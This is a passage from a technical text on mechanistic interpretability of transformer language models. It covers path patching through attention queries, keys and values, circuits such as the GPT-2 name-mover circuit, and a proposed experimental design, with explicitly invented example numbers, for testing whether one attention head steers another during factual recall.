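### Changing only the query, keys or values

Path patching can also replace just one of the receiver's inputs. If the sender's change enters only the query at the final position $i$, the receiver's new output is

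$$h_i^{(q)} = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i' \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) v_j W_O$$

If it enters only the values, the attention weights keep their clean values:

$$h_i^{(v)} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j' W_O$$

For the key route, the experimenter replaces $k_j$ and leaves the query and values unchanged. The sender's signal also has to reach the position where the receiver's input is computed, which is the final position for a mover head's query and "France" for the key or value it reads. The sender can write the signal there directly, or an intermediate component can move it there if the experimenter doesn't hold that component's output fixed.

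The separate effects need not add up. Suppose a receiver chooses between "France", with a score of 2, and an idle token, with a score of 0. It gives "France" a weight of 0.88. With a weight of 1, the value at "France" would add 5 to the logit of "French", and the idle token adds nothing. A patched query lowers the score for "France" to 0, while a patched value is worth only 1:

| Input replaced | Weight on "France" | Contribution to "French" | Change |
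|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 4.40 | – |
| Query | 0.50 | 2.50 | –1.90 |
| Value | 0.88 | 0.88 | –3.52 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | –3.90 |

The separate changes sum to –5.42, more than the effect of replacing both, because the attention weight multiplies the value. If a sender affects both the weight and the value, its total effect therefore can't be divided into a fixed share for each.

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied factual recall by asking Pythia-2.8b which sport each of 1,500 athletes played. They took the corrupted activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. Only a few components had a direct effect on the answer. The strongest head among them, L16H20, brings information about the sport from the athlete's name to the final position. It also affects the answer through a value route, by writing at the last token of the name, where later heads copy its output.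 Much of the effect of the next five heads, including L21H9, came through this route.

Both prompts in that experiment asked about a sport, so it traced information about the athlete and could not show whether the question changes what the later heads copy. In another test, the researchers gave the model only the athlete's name and could still read the sport fairly accurately from the vector at the name's last token. Much of that vector's content evidently does not depend on the question.

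### How S-inhibition heads direct name mover heads

The circuit in GPT-2 small is the standard example of earlier heads changing where later heads attend. Wang and colleagues again used sentences with three unrelated names as the corrupted prompts, then worked backwards from the output.

Path patching to the output identified L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 as the heads that most support the correct name. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the vector at each name after the first MLP and applied the head's value and output matrices, then the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L10H7 and L11H10 instead lowered the score of the name they attended to.

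Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They changed what each earlier head passed to those queries and measured the effect on the correct name's lead over the repeated one. Four heads stood out, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, which are the S-inhibition heads. Because the experiment changed the name movers' queries together, each score measures one earlier head's effect through the group, not through any single name mover.

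Wang and colleagues then patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, and the name movers' attention shifted from the correct name towards the first mention of the repeated name. Since only the queries received the patched information, the S-inhibition heads affect the answer at least partly by changing where the name movers attend.

They did not test the name movers' keys or values in the same way. They reasoned that the heads simply copy what they attend to, and that the correct name comes too early for its key to contain much about the task. The argument about keys is reasonable for these prompts, where the repetition comes after the correct name, but it would not hold for the France prompt, where the relation comes before the subject.

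The S-inhibition heads give the second mention of the repeated name an average attention weight of 0.51. Their output could tell the name movers which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of all four heads from prompts that changed these two pieces of information separately. The table shows the correct name's lead in logits:

| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Reversed position |
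|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | –0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | –1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | –3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 for the original position and –1 for the reversed one. $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and –1 for the other name. Position has more than twice the weight of the name, so most of the signal acts as a pointer to a position. A relation head could likewise direct a mover head without its output resembling a word such as "language". This experiment used ordinary activation patching, so the numbers include any effects that bypass the name movers.

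Wang and colleagues then traced the inputs to the S-inhibition heads. The largest effects came through these heads' values at the second mention of the repeated name, and four earlier heads supplied most of this information. Changing the position information in the four heads' outputs lowered the correct name's lead at least 88% as much as changing it in the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

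Two of these earlier heads, L0H1 and L3H0, supported the correct name through the S-inhibition heads' values but opposed it through their keys. Replacing all the inputs at once would have measured only the net effect. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect through the S-inhibition heads' queries.

### Using the connection in another task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found a similar circuit in GPT-2 medium and tested its connection between inhibition heads and mover heads on a different task. Each prompt gave a worked example, then described three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The model always answered with one of the three colours but was correct only 49.6% of the time.

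Path patching to the mover heads' queries showed that L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15 pass the mover heads information about which object the question refers to. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance for three colours. The inhibition heads, L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13, slightly hurt performance on this task. They attended to the colours, but no more to the wrong ones than to the correct one, and patching their path to the mover heads' queries increased the correct colour's lead by about 1% to 3%.

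The researchers then forced the inhibition heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same with L19H1, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to:

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| L19H1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The model still gave the right answer on every prompt it had originally got right. On those prompts, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average. Their direct contributions to the answer roughly tripled. Heads that had shown larger direct effects in path patching tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The two-name circuit predicts these downstream changes.

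The rise to 93.7% overstates what the inhibition heads achieve through the mover heads, because L19H1 lowers the scores of the wrong colours directly. Even the 81.5% result may include effects through other components, since the intervention changed the inhibition heads' whole output. The fall in attention is better evidence that the mover heads responded. The experimenters supplied the crucial information by making the heads attend to the wrong colours. The connection can evidently steer the mover heads when it carries the right signal, but it did not do so on this task without the intervention.

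### Tracking objects between boxes

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) patched queries and values separately. In a typical prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the question is what R contains. They made the corrupted prompts by shuffling the objects among the boxes.

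Working backwards through Gemma2-9B, they found a chain of head groups that alternates between the query and value routes. The last group attends to the sock and raises its score. An earlier group, which receives information through its values, sets the last group's queries. Their circuit assigns one route to each link, with roles modelled on an earlier study. In their main results, they don't compare the query and value effects of the same sender on the same receiver.

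After pruning, the circuit had 38 of the model's 672 heads. With the other heads set to their average outputs, it chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. But its average margin in favour of the right object was only 2.76, compared with 8.87 for the full model. The test keeps or removes whole heads, so it does not confirm each connection between them.

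Oh and Demberg went further with the group that sets the last group's queries. They suspected that these heads find the right box by matching a label in the query to labels in the keys. They estimated how queries and keys differ between labels, then added those differences to switch one label for another:

| What they changed | Shift in attention (log ratio) | Shift in logits towards the other object | Switched to the other label |
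|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | –0.28 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 47% |
| Keys at boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 31% |
| Keys at boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 42% |
| Query and keys together | –0.12 | 1.57 | 12% |

If the heads match labels, changing the query and keys together should make the two changes cancel out. Attention did return almost to normal, but the logits still moved about three times as far as with the random direction, so the effects on the answer did not fully cancel. Changing the keys at the boxes alone redirected attention but barely affected the answer, which is a good reason to measure both attention and the answer.

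In two Llama models, changing the keys shifted attention much more than changing the query did, and changing both did not restore the original attention. Models can apparently use similar groups of heads for the same task but encode the label differently in queries and keys.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used longer stories in which someone puts objects into boxes, removes them or moves them. They applied path patching to CodeLlama-13B to compare how it finds an object from the opening description with how it finds one that a later sentence adds. The model listed exactly the right objects on only about 19% of these prompts, so they traced the circuits on prompts where at least its first word was right.

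Each circuit had four groups of heads. The circuits shared many heads in the two groups nearest the output but few in the two earlier groups. Even so, the earliest group from one circuit could largely replace its counterpart in the other, so different heads can play much the same role. Tang and colleagues relied on earlier work on a simpler task for their account of which groups act through queries and which through values. Their own comparison tests only whether the groups are interchangeable.

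The researchers did not find a circuit for removing objects. Removal sentences clearly influenced the model's answers, but the researchers could not trace that influence to particular heads. Removal is hard to trace with patching because the correct result is the absence of an object, and natural contrasting prompts are often impossible because one cannot remove an object that isn't there. Other experiments showed that the model tags a removed object and then suppresses it in every box. When a sentence removed a hat from Box 0 although the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases.

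### Cheaper approximations

Path patching every connection takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 medium has 70,656 pairs of heads in different layers, so testing the query, key and value routes for all of them would take about 212,000 measurements per pair of prompts. Oh and Demberg report that path patching Gemma3-12B took about 16 hours on one H100 processor, although they tested only selected groups of receivers.

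Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a gradient, which measures how much the answer would change after a tiny change in a component. For a sender's effect through a receiver's query, the estimate is

$$\Delta Y \approx (s' - s)\, W_Q \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial q_r}$$

if normalisation keeps the same scale. Two forward runs provide the sender's values, and one backward pass provides the gradients, so the experimenter can estimate every connection at once.

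The gradient estimate assumes that the response is linear, but softmax is strongly nonlinear. Suppose a receiver head gives "France" a score of 6 and an idle token a score of 0, and full attention to "France" adds 5 to the logit of "French". A patched query lowers the score for "France" to –2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, which lowers the logit by 4.4. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.1, because the softmax curve is almost flat at a score of 6. The method can therefore miss the signal that makes a mover head attend strongly to its subject.

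An estimate from a single gradient can also exaggerate an effect. If the score rises from 0 to 8, the gradient predicts that the logit will rise by 10, but it can rise by only 2.5 before the attention weight reaches its maximum. Averaging gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted values reduces both errors, as does recalculating the softmax exactly, but each takes more computation. The single-gradient estimate for two senders together is also just the sum of their separate estimates, so it can't show that the two are redundant or that both are needed.

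The information flow routes method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts. It traces the output back through the largest contributions, much as Hakimi and colleagues did in OLMo-7B. But a sender can supply a large part of the receiver's input in directions that barely affect the receiver's queries, while a small contribution in the right direction can redirect its attention. In its basic form, the method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it traces what a head copies but not why the head attends to that position.

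Another approach divides the attention score itself. If $u_a$ are the parts of the residual stream at the final position and $w_b$ the parts at "France", then, with normalisation fixed and bias terms left out,

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \sum_a \sum_b \frac{(u_a W_Q) \cdot (w_b W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The parts can be whole head outputs or smaller features, which are directions that researchers associate with particular concepts. Each term gives the contribution of one pair, such as a "language" feature at the final position and a "country" feature at "France". This can identify a query signal that information flow routes would miss.

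A large term may not change the attention weight, though. If a sender adds 3 to the scores of "France" and every other token, softmax cancels the change. The experimenter therefore has to compare scores between positions. Features usually leave part of the original vector unexplained, and that remainder may contain the signal. The calculation also covers only the attention score, not the effect on the receiver's output or the answer.

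These methods are most useful for choosing which connections to path patch. An experimenter who tests only the top-ranked senders will not find out what the ranking missed. Path patching a random sample of low-ranked senders as well would give a rough estimate of how much it missed.

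## A full test of influence from a relation head to a mover head

To test whether L7H14 activates L14H7, an experimenter would need to combine ablation, activation patching and path patching on the same set of prompts. The design below is a proposal, and the results in its worked example are invented.

### Splitting the hypothesis into claims

The hypothesis of Yao and colleagues contains four claims:

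1. L7H14 changes how strongly L14H7 attends to the subject.
2. The change depends on which relation the prompt names, not just on whether the prompt asks for a fact.
3. The change makes the correct answer more likely.
4. L7H14 affects L14H7's attention more than other components do, as "predominantly activated" implies.

If L7H14 acted only through the value route, it would influence L14H7 without changing where L14H7 attends.

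Comparing L7H14 with other senders requires a suitable measure. Attention weights level off near 0 and 1, so the effect of one signal on them depends on what the other heads send. The logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights avoids this. If a sender's output changes from $s$ to $s'$ and the change reaches L14H7's query directly, the log ratio between the subject and another token changes by

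$$\Delta_s = \frac{(s' - s)\,W_Q \cdot (k_{\text{subject}} - k_{\text{other}})}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

as long as the keys and the scale of the layer normalisation stay fixed. The other token can be "The" at the start of the prompt, whose key never changes because nothing precedes it. The contributions of different senders add up, so a second head that sends the same signal cannot hide the direct effect of the first.

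L14H7's query depends on the earlier heads and MLPs and on the embeddings at the final position. Those embeddings are the same in every prompt that ends in "is", so they don't affect the comparison. "Predominantly" could reasonably mean that L7H14 supplies more than half of the summed change in log ratio. A weaker definition would require only that no other component supplies more than L7H14 does.

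### Decisions to make in advance

The main prompts pair "The official language of Brazil is" with "The official currency of Brazil is", and likewise for other countries. Each country's name and language should be single tokens, and the model should know the language. The experimenter should use France only for debugging, because the hypothesis came from it. The experimenter can also debug on half of the other countries and keep the rest for the test.

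A good measure for the answer is the correct language's logit minus the average logit of the other languages in the set. This difference stays the same if L7H14 merely promotes every language equally.

Munigety wrote down hypotheses before running the experiments on GPT-2 small. They included three possible results of ablating features that respond to particular names: the model's preference for the right name could disappear, weaken or stay the same. The test of L7H14 also needs criteria set in advance, including the smallest effect that counts, which could be a tenth of the difference between the ordinary runs for language and currency.

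### The steps

1. **Compare the unpatched runs.** Record L14H7's attention to the subject and its output on language and currency prompts. If they are the same on both, L14H7 has no response to the relation for L7H14 to explain.
2. **Check that both heads matter.** In the language run, replace L7H14's output with its output from the matching currency prompt and measure the correct language's lead. Do the same for L14H7 in a separate run.
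3. **Read L14H7's response.** Repeat the replacement of L7H14 and record where L14H7 attends and what it writes.
4. **Separate the query from the value.** Use path patching to send the changed output only to L14H7's query, then only to its keys, then only to its values.
5. **Separate direct from relayed influence.** Hold all the components between the two heads at their clean values, then let the MLPs respond, then let the heads respond too.
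6. **Follow the effect to the answer.** Insert L14H7's altered output into an otherwise clean run. Then replace L7H14's output while holding L14H7's output at its clean value, and see how much of the loss remains.
7. **Restore the signal.** Put L7H14's language output into the currency run. L14H7 should attend more to the subject, and the correct language's lead should grow. Repeat this with L14H7's output held at its currency value, which should remove most of the gain.

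The experiment should continue even if checking both heads shows only a small effect, because later components may compensate and other heads may relay the same information. Restoring the signal can still show L7H14's role.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ran a test like the restoration step. The task gives Gemma 2-2B example patterns of three arbitrary tokens, and the model has to complete another pattern by the same rule. The third token repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). One group of heads infers the rule, and later "retrieval" heads fetch the right token. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on the ABA rule was 1%. Adding a function vector for the rule raised accuracy to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel also set the nine retrieval heads to zero.

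The vector's effect clearly depends on the retrieval heads. But because these heads deliver the answer, zeroing them could spoil the result even if they did not respond to the vector. The proposed test therefore holds L14H7 at its value on the currency prompt, which blocks its response to L7H14 but keeps its normal output on that prompt.

Oh and Demberg suggest a useful addition to the step that traces the effect to the answer. In their task, Gemma2-9B had to report what a box contained. They copied only the attention patterns of one group of heads from a second prompt. When the second prompt required the model to look at a different box, the logit of the object in that box rose by 6.79. When the second prompt kept the layout but named new objects, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.26. The patterns therefore carried information about where to look but almost none about which object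 was there.

The experimenter could copy L14H7's attention pattern from "The official language of Brazil is" into "The official currency of Mexico is". If only the attention pattern matters, "Spanish" should become more likely and "Portuguese" should not.

### What each structure predicts

The table adds a relay, a general signal and duplicate senders to the five structures that could produce the right answer. "Swap" means replacing L7H14's output in the language run with its output from the currency run.

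| Structure | Swap reaches only L14H7's query | Swap reaches only L14H7's values | Swap reaches everything, but L14H7's output is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query route | Attention to the subject falls | No change | Most of the loss in the lead disappears |
| Value route | No change | L14H7 attends as before but writes something different | Most of the loss disappears |
| Separate addition | No change | No change | All languages fall together, so the lead stays the same |
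| Combination in an MLP | No change | No change | The loss remains |
| Separate reading | No change | No change | There is no loss to begin with |
| Relay through other components | No change until those components can respond | No change until those components can respond | Most of the loss disappears |
| General signal that the prompt asks for a fact about a country | No change | No change | There is no loss to begin with |
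| Duplicate senders | The log ratio falls, but the attention weight may barely change | No change | Any small loss disappears |

The row for duplicate senders assumes that the senders use the query route. The row for a relay assumes that L7H14 has no direct connection to L14H7, although a real model could have both a relay and a direct connection.

The general-signal and separate-reading explanations predict the same results here. A prompt such as "The long history of Brazil is" can distinguish them because it is the same length but does not call for a particular fact. If L7H14 sends a general signal, its output from this prompt should weaken L14H7, but its output from the currency prompt should not.

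### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose L14H7 divides its attention between the subject and "The", and that each 0.1 of attention to the subject adds 0.5 to the correct language's lead. Suppose also that the whole difference in attention between the two questions comes from L14H7's query. All the numbers below are made up and represent averages over the test countries:

| Run | Attention to the subject | Log ratio | Correct language's lead |
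|---|---|---|---|
| Language run, unchanged | 0.70 | 0.85 | 6.0 |
| L14H7 takes its currency output | 0.20 | –1.39 | 3.5 |
| L7H14 takes its currency output | 0.46 | –0.16 | 4.5 |
| The same, with L14H7 held at its clean output | 0.70 | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| L7H14's currency output reaches only L14H7's query | 0.60 | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| L7H14's currency output reaches only L14H7's values | 0.70 | 0.85 | 6.0 |
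| A layer-10 head's currency output reaches only L14H7's query | 0.54 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| L7H14 takes its output from another country's language prompt | 0.68 | 0.75 | 5.9 |
| Currency run, unchanged | 0.20 | –1.39 | 2.5 |
| Currency run with L7H14's language output | 0.40 | –0.41 | 3.8 |

L7H14 changes L14H7's attention. Replacing L7H14's output lowers the log ratio by 1.01. The direct connection to L14H7's query accounts for 0.44 of this drop, and the rest comes through other components. L7H14 does not affect L14H7 through the value route.

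The signal also depends on the relation. L7H14's output from another country's language prompt lowers the log ratio by only 0.10, a tenth of the effect of its currency output. The answer is affected too. The correct language's lead falls by 1.5, and holding L14H7 at its clean output recovers 1.2 of that. Restoring the signal in the currency run has the opposite effect, as expected.

But L7H14 does not account for most of L14H7's activation. Changing the whole question lowers the log ratio by 2.24. Of this drop, L7H14 directly contributes 0.44 (20%), while the layer-10 head contributes 0.69 (31%). Even including its indirect effects through other components, L7H14 accounts for 45%.

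The layer-10 head may be passing on L7H14's signal. The experimenter can check by replacing L7H14's output while holding the layer-10 head's output fixed. If the log ratio then falls by only 0.44, the layer-10 head carries the entire relayed part of L7H14's effect. The experimenter would conclude from these numbers that L7H14 helps direct L14H7, partly through another head, but is not its main source of information about the relation.

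### Controls

A **donor** is the run that supplies a replacement output. Wessel's donors followed the same rule as the target prompt but had no tokens in common with it. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the rule-inferring heads from ten-example donors into one-example prompts raised accuracy on the ABA rule to 83%, whether or not the donor shared tokens with the target. In Gemma 2-2B, donors with different tokens had only 69% of the effect of matched donors, so these heads carried some information about the particular tokens as well as the rule.

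Wessel also patched one prompt, which contained two tokens and no examples, from donors that followed different rules. Gemma 2-2B tended to answer with the first token when the donor followed ABA and with the second when it followed ABB. Accuracy was 56% for ABA and 73% for ABB, compared with 1% and 8% without patching.

The test of L7H14 requires two comparisons. L14H7 should change when the donor has the same subject but a different relation, and it should stay almost unchanged when the donor has the same relation but a different subject.

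**Other heads.** Comparing L7H14 with all 223 other heads that L14H7 can read from is more informative than comparing it with only the 15 others in layer 7. A given head has a 6.25% chance of ranking first out of 16, so even if L7H14 has the largest effect in its layer, the result misses the usual 5% threshold. With the log-ratio formula, the larger comparison takes little compute.

**Vector size.** A large change to the residual stream can disturb the model regardless of the change's content. In Wessel's test, random vectors of the same size as the function vector gave 0.5% accuracy, compared with 86% for the function vector itself. But a random direction is a weak control because it will barely overlap with the directions that L14H7's query reads. A stronger control is to take the difference between L7H14's outputs on capital and currency prompts, rescale it to the size of the language–currency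 difference, and add it instead.

**Word order.** The experimenter should repeat the test with prompts that put the subject first, such as "Fact: Brazil has the official language of". The causal mask then rules out any influence through the key or value at "Brazil".

Circuits can depend heavily on how prompts are worded. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common search method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar result for the two-name task, where templates fall into "prompt families" with different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants and showed that a circuit found on one variant often failed on the other.

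The interventions have to be repeated on each paraphrase. In Munigety's experiments, restoring L9H9 in GPT-2 small still recovered 0.96 of the effect after rewording, compared with 1.02 before. But some features that still responded to the right names in altered prompts had a much weaker effect on the answer. Similarly, L7H14 could attend to the relation in a paraphrase without L14H7 using it.

**Held-out relations.** The experimenter should also try donor prompts that were not used to design the test. For example, "The people of Brazil mostly speak" calls for a language without using the words "official" or "language". If L7H14's output at the end of that prompt supports L14H7 as well as its usual language output does, the signal concerns the relation and not those two words. Its output for an unrelated question, such as a country's largest city, should weaken L14H7 much as the currency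 output does.

### Statistics

The uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of countries and prompts, since the experimenter can measure every sender. Repeated runs on one prompt add no evidence because they give the same result. The experimenter should therefore treat each country as one observation and resample countries to calculate confidence intervals. Countries that share a language are not fully independent, so the experimenter should also check whether the result holds when each language counts once.

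Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for circuits. Three strict tests require that a circuit perform as well as the full model, that removing it eliminate the information relevant to the task, and that it contain no unnecessary edges. They also compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit must beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% level, that it is better than at least 90% of random circuits.

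Two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three strict tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed a single test, and the circuits for the two-name task and for comparing years passed none. Yet these two were more faithful to the full model than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. About 20% of the edges in the two-name circuit and half of those in the year circuit could be removed without much loss. Being more faithful than random circuits is therefore weak evidence that every edge in a circuit matters.

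The test for unnecessary edges adapts easily to a single connection. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove an edge from that path, and use the resulting change as a baseline. For L14H7, the baseline would be the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs to its query.

Two of the strict tests count a failure to find a difference as success, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. A small, noisy experiment could pass them easily. For the same reason, a high p-value is not enough to show that L7H14 has no effect. The whole interval for the effect has to lie within the range that the experimenter decided in advance to treat as negligible.

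Searching all the senders for other influential heads also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 223 other heads, 5% becomes about 0.022%. A one-sided sign test on 12 countries could not reach that threshold even if all 12 agreed, so the test would need at least 13 countries, all agreeing.

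### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a broader test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The experimenter states a hypothesis about which differences between prompts matter to each part of the model, then replaces internal values with values from other prompts that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

The same-relation donor is a small version of this test. If L7H14 gives L14H7 only the information that the question is about a language, L7H14's output on the Brazil prompt should be interchangeable with its output on the Mexico prompt. But the swap would also be harmless if L14H7 didn't use L7H14's output, so passing the test is weak evidence unless the currency donor does have an effect.

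Full causal scrubbing treats every path through the model separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls it rigorous but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. About 3.1 billion paths connect L7H14 to L14H7, even without distinguishing token positions. The hypothesis also doesn't cover most of the model, so the experimenter can use scrubbing to test this connection but not a complete explanation of how the model recalls the language.

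### Could the choice of ablation decide the result?

Miller and colleagues tested how much the score of the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small depends on the method. The original researchers had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's lead for the correct name. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below zero. The score depended on whether Miller and colleagues replaced whole components or single edges, which values they inserted, and whether they distinguished between token positions.

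The percentage recovered even depended on whether it was calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the lead is 5 for one country and 0.1 for another, and an intervention recovers a lead of 2.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The separate percentages are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Adding up the leads first gives 2.7 out of 5.1, or 53%. The proposed test avoids most of this problem by reporting changes in log ratios and logits before any percentages.

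Miller and colleagues argue, in effect, that the choice of ablation is part of the question. This is their reply to what one could object, that a test so influenced by the method will reflect the experimenter's choices more than the model. Their example is a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the preceding letters are "x". One edge supplies only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, but replacing it with a value from another input preserves it, so the edge matters only if working out positions counts as part of the task.

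This matters for the France circuit, which Yao and colleagues found by setting edges to zero. Zeroing L7H14's connection removes any output that the head writes regardless of the question, along with any that depends on the relation. The claim about the relation therefore has to be tested with the currency swap, and the other ablations can only help to interpret the result.

Patching can also mislead by mixing values from different prompts. Shi and colleagues found that, on two tasks, inserting values from altered prompts throughout the model did less damage than inserting them only in the circuit. A donor prompt with the same relation creates a similar mixture without changing the question, so it gives an estimate of the damage caused by the mixing itself.

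### Could another circuit explain the same behaviour?

A harder objection is that finding one working circuit does not rule out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do this perfectly on their own. On average, each part had 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

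Results from such a small network may not tell us much about language models, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They found fewer explanations when they trained networks on up to four tasks at once, which gives some hope that the problem is smaller in models that perform many tasks. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

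Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report a similar problem in GPT-2. They searched for circuits for the two-name task and penalised overlap with those already found. Two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges each chose the right name every time, though they shared only 96 edges. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads because they think several mechanisms support the task during normal operation.

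The second circuit's success in isolation does not establish that it could do the task within the full model. Removing the smaller circuit's edges from the full model left more than 90% of the second circuit in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share are crucial, or the remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that pruning with zeros or averages may create a new solution instead of revealing the one the model uses. In their comparison on the two-name task, three methods removed 43%, 59% and 76% of GPT-2's heads, but the circuits that remained all had accuracy between 93% and 96%.

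The proposed test checks whether a particular change in L7H14 alters L14H7 while the rest of the model keeps running. It does not search for a circuit that works alone. The result remains true of GPT-2 medium even if other circuits also produce "Portuguese", but it cannot support the stronger claim that this connection is *the* mechanism for recalling official languages.

Several interpretations of L7H14's signal could also fit the results. The signal might represent "language", "the answer is an adjective of nationality" or something with no simple description. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept this ambiguity and judge an explanation by whether it predicts and controls behaviour. Testing on held-out relations makes that standard more demanding, because the interpretations lead to different predictions there.

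### Results that would refute the hypothesis

The following results would count against particular claims, provided that the intervals are narrow enough and the test countries did not help to shape the hypothesis:

- **L7H14 does not influence L14H7.** Swapping L7H14's output has a negligible effect on L14H7's log ratio and output, both when the experimenter removes the language signal and when they restore it. The direct effect on the log ratio cannot be hidden by duplicate senders. A relayed effect could be, so the experimenter should also replace L7H14 together with the strongest other senders.
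- **L7H14 does not signal the relation.** Its output from another country's language prompt weakens L14H7 as much as its currency output does, or only setting it to zero has any effect.
- **L7H14 changes what L14H7 copies, not where it attends.** The effect appears when the change reaches L14H7's values and is absent when it reaches the query or keys.
- **The influence does not help the answer.** L14H7's attention changes, but inserting its altered output into a clean run does not reduce the correct language's lead, even with later components held fixed to prevent compensation.
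- **L7H14 is not the predominant sender.** It supplies half or less of the change in log ratio, or less than another component under the weaker definition.

The hypothesis that L7H14 signals the relation to L14H7 could still be right if L7H14 were not the main sender. It would be wrong for these prompts if L7H14 had no influence on L14H7, or influenced it without signaling the relation. If a positive result disappeared when the prompts were paraphrased, the claim would be limited to one wording.

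The simplest test that could refute L7H14's influence on L14H7 needs no patching. It checks whether L14H7 attends to Brazil just as strongly, and writes "Portuguese" just as clearly, when the question is about currency or the capital. If it does, L14H7 would be behaving like the subject heads that supply a fact regardless of the question, and L7H14 would have no relation-dependent response to activate.
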